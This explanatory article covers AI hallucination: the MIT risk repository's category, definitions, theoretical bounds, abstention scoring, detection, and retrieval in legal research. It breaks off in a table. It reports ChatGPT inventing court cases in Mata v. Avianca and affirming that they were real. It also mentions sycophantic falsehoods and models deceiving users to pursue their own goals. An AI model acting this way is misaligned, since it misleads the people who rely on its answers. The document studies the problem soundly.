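# False or misleading information from AI: the MIT AI Risk Repository category

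## What the MIT category covers and where its boundaries lie

"False or misleading information" is one of 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that collects and sorts the risks people have attributed to artificial intelligence. The category, numbered 3.1, covers AI systems that misinform people by accident, such as when a chatbot recommends an unsafe dose of a medicine, cites a court case that never took place, or attributes a crime to an innocent person. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Researchers usually call a model's plausible but false or unsupported statement a hallucination, although they disagree about what the word should cover.

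People still disagree about whether developers can train models to admit ignorance, whether access to sources stops models from making false statements, and who should be held responsible for the harm these errors cause. The repository's definitions are a useful place to start because they are meant to separate accidental falsehoods from several similar problems.

### How researchers built the repository

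The repository is a review of existing lists of risks, not a record of accidents. Its first version, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), came out in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. Three later releases added 31 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The current count is 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), published in the journal *Patterns*.

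For the original review, Slattery and colleagues searched the Scopus database and seven preprint servers, followed up references and consulted experts, and found 17,288 distinct records. A machine-learning tool put the records most likely to qualify first, so the reviewers stopped after screening 7,945 titles and abstracts. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The other 31 documents were added later through recommendations. The team copied the risks from each document in the original wording.

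The team sorted the risks by trying to fit the entries into an existing classification and revising its headings until the relevant entries had a place. For the subject headings, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It had two misinformation headings, one for spreading false information and another for causing material harm by doing so, for example in medicine or law. The team removed the material-harm heading in the first revision, and the definition of 3.1 now includes that harm.

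The repository classifies the same risks in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy records which entity causes a risk (a human, an AI system, or something else), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. "Intentional" here means that the outcome is expected from pursuing a goal. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, from discrimination to AI system safety, and then into 24 subdomains.

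### What the definition includes

Subdomain 3.1 covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". According to Slattery and colleagues, this may give people false beliefs and weaken their ability to make informed choices, and those who act on the beliefs may suffer physical, emotional or material harm. The Misinformation domain's other subdomain, 3.2, covers harm to society at large when personalised content locks people into "filter bubbles" until they no longer share a picture of reality.

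The paper's supplement lists four common sources of error. Training data are noisy, so a model learns mistakes along with facts. In sampling, the software picks each word partly by chance from the likely candidates, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The model's knowledge also goes out of date. Fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text, can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

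The supplement describes the physical, emotional and material harms as indirect because they depend on a person's own decision. It identifies mental health, physical health, law and finance as high-stakes areas, and gives the example of a consumer who harms themselves or others after a model gives misleading information about medical drugs.

The definition depends mainly on the word "inadvertently", but the database only partly supports it. Coders recorded an AI system as the cause of 87% of the risks in 3.1 and humans as the cause of 4%. They marked 58% as unintentional and 9% as intentional, and could not determine intent for another 32%. This is probably because coders had to record each risk as its source presented it, and many risk lists don't specify whether the falsehood was intentional.

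### One piece of drug advice, six categories

Suppose a chatbot says that two medicines are safe to take together when the combination is dangerous. This answer can belong in at least six subdomains, depending on how it came about and what one blames for it. The table lists each version, with the cause and intent that Slattery and colleagues most often recorded for that subdomain and the subdomain's share of the database.

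| Subdomain | The drug advice as an instance of it | Usual cause | Usual intent | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | The chatbot produces the claim by accident | AI (87%) | Unintentional (58%) | 3% | 37% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | A propagandist uses AI to spread the claim | Human (72%) | Intentional (89%) | 6% | 51% |
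| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | The user trusts the chatbot beyond its competence | Human (45%) | Unintentional (58%) | 4% | 33% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | The model misleads the user to further a goal of its own | AI (74%) | Intentional (52%) | 7% | 49% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | The model has the skill to deceive people convincingly | AI (90%) | Intentional (70%) | 5% | 26% |
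| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | The system is simply bad at pharmacology | AI (66%) | Unintentional (72%) | 8% | 56% |

Intent distinguishes an accidental falsehood from propaganda, even when the wording is identical. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues from communication research that this difference matters in practice. Fact-checking and similar remedies often assume a communicator who believes something or wants to persuade, which a hallucination lacks.

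In principle, intent also separates 3.1 from 7.1 and 7.2. The latter two, which both include deception, began as one subdomain. The team split it to separate an AI system's misaligned behaviour from the capabilities that make such behaviour dangerous.

The boundary with 5.1 is less clear. The supplement illustrates overreliance with a person in a mental health crisis who turns for psychotherapy to an AI they have formed a connection with, and receives destructive advice. This case could also fall under 3.1, because the harm required both bad advice and misplaced trust.

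The boundary between 3.1 and 7.3 is the weakest. Cause and intent don't separate the two, because an AI system acting unintentionally accounts for 55% of the entries in 3.1 and 50% of those in 7.3. The most workable reading is that 3.1 covers what a person comes to believe and 7.3 covers whether a system does its job. On that reading, a self-driving car that misreads a road sign belongs only in 7.3, but a chatbot that gets a drug interaction wrong still belongs in both. The chatbot may also fit 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content", because the supplement lists hazardous or misleading high-risk advice there too.

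Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that domains overlap, but their coders had to put each risk in the "single most relevant category". The figure for 3.1 is therefore the number of risks that one coder judged to fit 3.1 best, and some other risks that involve false information are in other categories.

### How much attention the category gets

Subdomain 3.1 accounts for 3% of the risks, or about fifty entries, and appears in 37% of the documents. Misinformation as a whole is the least common of the seven domains. It accounts for 5% of the risks and appears in 47% of the documents, while AI system safety accounts for 26% of the risks and appears in 78% of the documents.

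The 3% is a poor guide to importance because it depends on how finely each framework divides its risks. A framework contributes one entry if it covers all false output in one line, but ten if it divides cyberattacks into ten kinds. The share of documents avoids that problem. The review also excluded documents about a single category of risk, which left out all of the large specialist literature on hallucination.

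The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists 105 incidents under 3.1, 253 under 7.3 and 84 under 4.1. Accidental falsehood (3.1) makes up about 11% of the 988 incidents in the set, more than three times its share of the risk entries. These counts change over time, and an earlier copy of the same listing had 88 incidents under 3.1 and 252 under 7.3.

These counts are only a rough guide, because a language model classified the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet summarises the reports on each incident and assigns the categories, then is prompted again to rate the severity of the harm. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius advises treating any patterns as illustrative. The data are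 also incomplete, since journalists cover only some incidents and, as TIME reports, not all of those reach the database.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of how incidents are classified. Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents separately, disagreeing on some labels, then agreed on a common answer to compare with those of eight models. On the 24 subdomains, the models that fell short of the human level of agreement did so by about one incident, which means little in a sample of ten. The test allowed only one category per incident, as the tracker does, and the initiative suggests that future versions could score the relevance of each category instead. That change would help subdomain 3.1 more than most, because many of its incidents may currently be classified under 7.3.

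Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't estimate how likely or severe each risk is, or explain how risks interact. They also acknowledge that a single reviewer coded each entry, consulting the team where necessary, and that nobody has formally tested whether people outside the team would sort new risks the same way. Because 3.1 and 7.3 overlap, such a test could well change the numbers.

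### What counts as a hallucination

Language model researchers' main term for what the repository calls false information is "hallucination", and they use it loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces how its meaning changed. In early work on automatic summaries and similar tasks, a hallucination was content that departed from the source document. With large language models, the word came to cover statements that conflict with real-world facts, and some researchers now reserve it for errors that a model states with unwarranted confidence.

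The first two senses correspond to two kinds of error. A factuality error is a claim that conflicts with the facts. A faithfulness error is a claim that the document given to the system doesn't support, even if the claim is true. If a model summarizing a drug leaflet copies a misprinted dose, it makes a factuality error but stays faithful to the leaflet. If it silently substitutes the correct dose, it makes only a faithfulness error. Shao recounts a case similar to the first from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The repository's definition easily covers factuality errors, but it covers faithfulness errors only when they give a reader a false idea of what the document contains.

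It is less settled whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey is small, but the gap is wide enough to matter, because an experiment that counts "I'm not sure, but maybe" as a hallucination measures something different from one that doesn't.

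Some researchers would replace "hallucination" with "confabulation", a clinical term for false narratives that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" more narrowly. To classify an error, they ask the model the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", because the information was accessible and the model misapplied it. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If every version fails but the model expresses doubt at least once, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

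The labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, though they still depend on which wordings were tried. One more paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit. The distinction is useful because rewording the prompt or changing the settings can correct a semantic illusion, while a confabulation probably needs outside information or retraining. Among the repository's sources of error, outdated knowledge should lead to confabulation and unlucky sampling to semantic illusion.

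### Truthful systems and honest ones

None of these terms settles whether a wrong answer is more like a mistake or a lie. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if its statements are true and honest if its statements match its beliefs. An evaluator can check the statement "It's a bird" for truthfulness by looking at the object, but checking it for honesty requires finding out what the system believes. A chatbot with mistaken information about a drug can be honest but untruthful, which is the typical case in 3.1. A model that has the right information but conceals it to serve a goal is dishonest and belongs under 7.1.

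Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI. Truthfulness does not require a theory of what it means for a machine to believe something, and it is stricter, since a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest as well. If training rewards a false statement and evaluators check only for honesty, a system can pass by coming to believe the falsehood, a loophole that a truthfulness standard closes. Because perfect truthfulness is impossible, they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning claims that carry too high a risk of being wrong when the AI of the day could be expected to notice that risk. They concede that somebody would have to judge what is true, and that political interests might capture the judges.

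Evans and colleagues' account also makes the repository's word "inadvertently" hard to apply. They define a lie without mentioning intent, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. They warn that training on clicks could produce such statements without the developers' knowledge. Sycophancy arises in the same way, because training favours flattering falsehoods that users approve of, even though the developer never wanted them. The repository counts sycophantic fine-tuning among the sources of accidental error, but under this definition some of the resulting falsehoods come close to lies.

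One obvious way to comply with a standard against negligent falsehoods is to decline to answer. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to a question about a medicine makes no false statement about it. But declining is useful, and not just safe, only if the chatbot's confidence matches how often it is right.

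## Whether language models can be trained to admit what they do not know

Researchers call this match calibration. A well-calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Such a model could abstain by replying "I don't know" whenever its confidence is too low for the stakes. People disagree about how much this can help. Some argue that every language model must make false statements, whatever its developers do. Others argue that models keep making them largely because developers rank models with tests that reward guessing.

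### The case that false statements are unavoidable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the most general argument for the first view. In its formal world, a computable function (a rule that some program could carry out) gives the one correct answer to each question. A language model is also a computable function that turns questions into answers. The model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

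The proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It uses a table with a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every possible question. Each cell holds that model's answer. In an invented world, the correct answer to question 1 differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal, so every model in the table gets at least one question wrong. A program could compute both the table and the changes, so the invented world fits the definition.

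A small change to the argument gives every model infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, each model is wrong about every question from its own place in the list onwards. This holds for any architecture, training data or prompts. A model also can't remove all its errors by checking its own work, because a model combined with its checks is another model in the list.

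The proof relies on a world built specifically to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think pharmacology or case law works that way. It also gives no error rate. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that some errors are inevitable but deny that this explains the failures people meet in practice. A model can give wrong answers to infinitely many possible questions while almost never making an error on the ones people ask.

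*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a rate for hallucination. Its theorem concerns base models, which have only been pretrained to predict text. It covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from a rule. It also assumes error-free training data, so mistakes in the data don't contribute to the rate.

The rate depends on the share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training data, known as the singleton rate. Statisticians have long used singletons to estimate what a sample has missed. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet seen.

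Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of a particular person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. About 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will then be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates its data will answer these as readily as the others, and each guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. We should therefore expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

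*Innovation* (2026), a later study, notes that one version of the theorem's bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough, unless one assumes something about how evenly probability spreads over the unseen facts. The theorem also does not explain every kind of invention. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to make them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity. They also caution that hallucination is not necessarily inevitable, since later stages of training can reduce it.

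### The case that tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) agree that errors begin in pretraining and ask why those errors persist after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

Their account of pretraining links producing true statements to recognising them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, and divide them into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Then build a quiz that draws half its items from the training text, all of it valid, and half at random from E. Any base model can take this quiz. Its answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. The result is:

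err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the quiz it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above 1/|E| and the total probability of those same statements in the training text. If a model gets 10% of the quiz wrong and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it generates is false.

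The factor of 2 arises because both kinds of quiz mistake lead to false output, while each half of the quiz counts for only 50% of the score. A model that wrongly accepts errors gives them enough probability to generate them. When a calibrated model wrongly rejects valid text, it must put the missing probability on other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are errors. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

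Kalai and colleagues also extend the singleton result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For the 10,000 birthdays above, the correction is about 0.90, which exceeds the singleton rate of 0.20, so the 20% is an estimate rather than a proven minimum. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, a calibrated base model has a proven error rate of at least about 18%.

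The second half of the argument is about incentives. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false statement.

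They propose that each question come with a stated confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper's list of examples gives 2, apparently a slip). A model that is 60% sure would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the first model would earn an average of 0.6 points by guessing.

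Stating the threshold lets a single model do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. Developers would have to guess how cautious to make the model if the penalty were hidden. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to use this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on decision theory and a survey of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules. Their paper shows that instructions alone may not be enough to make a model admit what it does not know. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

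### Whether the proofs apply to a model that can abstain

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They argue that once it answers any question outside its training data, the diagonal argument can construct a formal world in which that answer is wrong. This is true but matters little in practice. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple counterexample, a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can do sums that aren't in its database, and its answer to 3 + 8 would be wrong only in a formal world where the sum is not 11. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only models that learn from examples, so they exempt systems that draw on outside knowledge.

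Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers calibrated base models, which they define as models that produce each piece of information about as often as real text does. A model that replies "I don't know" where the text would give a date no longer fits that definition, so the theorem does not apply to it. The model can still be calibrated in the sense that matters for abstention, where, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Post-training can damage that kind of calibration too. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and less closely afterwards.

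The proofs therefore allow for a model that rarely makes false statements, but they don't show how many useful answers it would have to give up. Some of that loss may be avoidable, since recognising a gap in knowledge can be easier than filling it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in that language, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate its confidence each time.

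### What abstaining costs in practice

TruthfulQA, an early test published by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2022, measured how often models repeat common human misconceptions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presented a test of short factual questions that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and "not attempted". Reporting all three matters because models with similar accuracy can give very different numbers of incorrect answers.

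OpenAI's post compares two of its older models on SimpleQA. o4-mini was correct on 24% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, and its accuracy was only two points lower. It was still wrong more than half the time when it answered. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining.

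Newer models do much better on a test that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* contains difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. On the current version, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led an earlier listing with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, before the question set changed.

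The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% does not mean that 11% of its responses were false. The table gives a fuller breakdown for Carbon and Fable 5.1, calculated from the published scores, and adds the score per 100 questions with a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer. The Omniscience figures are approximate and count partial answers as abstentions.

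| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 45 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true in a quiz, but it is very unlikely to be true for advice about drug interactions.

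Reducing hallucination further means giving up more correct answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 4%. Since its net score is outside the top three, it must get fewer than half the questions right. In an earlier listing from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right, which presumably made up most of the test.

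Developers' own tests show a similar pattern. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published test results, describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the Claude 5 models, did on a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model was wrong on 12.1% of questions, the lowest rate among the models compared, but it answered "Unsure" on 55.2% and was correct on only about a third.

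A model that abstains well in one setting may not do so in another. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated environments where a program tracks the true state. Some questions could not be answered from what the model had been shown, and the right response was to say so. In simple grid worlds, GPT-5.5 got only 0.1% of these questions wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 got 3.4% wrong. When the questions were about long records of real software work, models had trouble identifying when to abstain.

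### Detecting errors from a model's answers

A separate check can also decide when a model should abstain. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which a model's internal state, or its answers to further questions, helped reveal when its statements were false. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning.

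The software first samples several answers, say ten, and groups those that mean the same thing, such as "7 March" and "March 7th". Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. The software then works out the share p of answers in each group and adds up −p ln p over all the groups to get the entropy. If ten answers split 4/3/3, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten agree, it is 0. A system could withhold an answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit, though sampling ten answers takes much more computing than sampling one.

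The method works well for the birthday example, because a model that is guessing tends to name a different date each time. It misses errors that the model repeats, since ten identical false answers also have an entropy of 0. It can also underrate errors that vary only a little. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. The entropy of those answers can't exceed 0.69, so they would look more reliable than the 4/3/3 split even though all ten were wrong.

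A model can make confident errors even when it has the knowledge it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus a fact that ruled one of them out. Across eight setups using GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute this to strong associations from training that override the details of the question. For example, many models advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, because short distances usually go with walking. On 500 everyday questions of this type, the four model families' error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

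These results count against the view that better scoring would be enough. Penalties train a model not to answer when it is unsure, but they help less when it is confident for the wrong reasons. But Hu and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unclear how many of these errors a well-calibrated model would have caught.

It is also hard to tell how well the available detectors work. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of detection benchmarks, found that the benchmarks define the task too differently for their scores to be comparable. Some judge a whole response, others check each claim, and others ask the detector to mark the false words. In one illustration, the same detector output scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marked errors by character, word, name or sentence. Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that tolerates differences in where people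 mark the start and end of an error, but it gives a perfect score for flagging a single character inside each error. A detector's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how many false statements it would catch in a medical chatbot's answers.

### What result would decide between the two views

To test this directly, researchers could post-train two copies of the same base model, one with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring and the other with penalties for wrong answers based on stated confidence thresholds. They would then give both versions new questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and report correct answers, errors and abstentions separately. The questions should include rare facts and trick questions like the car wash one.

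If the second view is right, the version trained with penalties should keep errors below 50%, 25% and 10% of the answers it gives at the three thresholds, and the answers it withholds should mainly be ones that were likely to be wrong. If errors stayed above those limits, or fell only in proportion to correct answers, as they would if the model abstained at random, developers could reduce false statements only by making models much less useful, which is a practical version of the first view. Neither result would refute Xu and colleagues' proof, because it concerns all possible questions and no experiment can test them all.

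## Whether access to sources stops false statements in legal work

A system can look up what it does not know instead of declining to answer. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds to use in its answer. Legal work is a good test of retrieval because lawyers must cite their sources and their opponents have good reason to check them. The best-known failure, a 2023 New York case, shows what can happen without retrieval.

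Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

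According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it produced a general argument that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, with prompts such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of cases that did not exist.

A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief after reading it for style, without looking up the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel searched too, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers filed more text from ChatGPT. One of the supposed opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges but had another case's docket number, and Castel called its legal analysis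 "gibberish". When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases.

The lawyers eventually admitted that six of the decisions were fake. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them.

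An invented case is a reference failure, in which the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. In a content failure, the source does not support the claim, even if it is real. Both occurred in *Mata*. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, to support its bankruptcy argument, but *Rimstat* is about sanctions for attorney misconduct. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI errors, lists ten instances of fabricated case law in *Mata* and seven of misrepresented case law.

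### What retrieval is supposed to fix

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, thinks better software can remove much of the problem. He calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue" and largely credits improved models and tools for a recent fall in the number of cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Makers of legal research tools have made stronger claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues note in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations in 2023. That promise is plausible for reference failures, since software can be limited to linking cases in its database, but it doesn't cover whether the answer describes the linked case accurately.

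Sceptics expect models with retrieval to misdescribe real sources instead of inventing fake ones, which is harder to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool from Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. The tool matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million, so anyone can find out in seconds whether a case exists. Checking whether the case supports the point it is cited for "still takes a careful read".

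Both sides could be right about reference failures. Their disagreement is over whether retrieval reduces content failures.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

If Schwartz had asked a tool with retrieval, the software would first have turned his question into a search query and compared it with an index of passages from court decisions. Some systems look for shared words, while others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together.

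The search can fail because there is nothing to find. Avianca's lawyers argued that no existing authority supported Mata's position. If they were right, the correct answer was that no supporting cases existed. But a search that ranks passages by similarity always has a closest match, however irrelevant. The model may then build an argument on that passage or rely on what it learned in training.

Next, the software adds a few of the highest-ranked passages to the model's prompt. These can easily be the wrong ones, because a passage worded like the question may not state the law. Judges often describe an argument at length before rejecting it, and a later court may have overturned a decision that matches the question.

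The model then writes an answer and attaches citations. It may misread a passage, for example by presenting what one side argued as what the court decided. It may also go beyond the passage, for example by applying a ruling about unpaid debts to injuries on aircraft. In both cases, the citation leads to a real decision.

The collection a tool searches can also contain false material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that after Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an example, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days, they replaced the text with an image. A retrieval tool that searched either database in the meantime could have found and cited *Varghese*.

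### What tests of retrieval have found

Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their plan in advance and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its cited source did not support it. The tools, which all used retrieval, hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library notes. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often. The first version of the paper appeared in May 2024, so these figures describe products that are now more than two years old.

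In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' set. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The instructions required a citation for every factual claim.

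To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the three fields with citations, taking up to five claims from each answer. A judging system based on GPT-5-mini searched for each cited source, opened the full text where it could, and checked whether the source existed as described and supported the claim. In programming, it instead checked whole answers for invented software packages and functions. The table shows the percentage of claims, or of answers in programming, that failed.

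| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. It helped least in law, where GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it, though the difference is too small to mean much. Without search, GPT-5.2's error rate on the legal questions varied between 25.7% and 33.5% across three levels of reasoning effort, and was 46.4% with reasoning off. Search may have helped little in law because many of the questions were like those in bar exams, so the models may already have known much of the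 relevant law.

Fan and colleagues also counted reference and content failures separately for the research questions. A claim can fail in both ways, such as when the cited paper does not exist. Subtracting the reference failures from all failed claims gives the share that cited a real source correctly but misdescribed it, which is the error that sceptics of retrieval worry about.

| Share of claims about research papers (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
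|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failures | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
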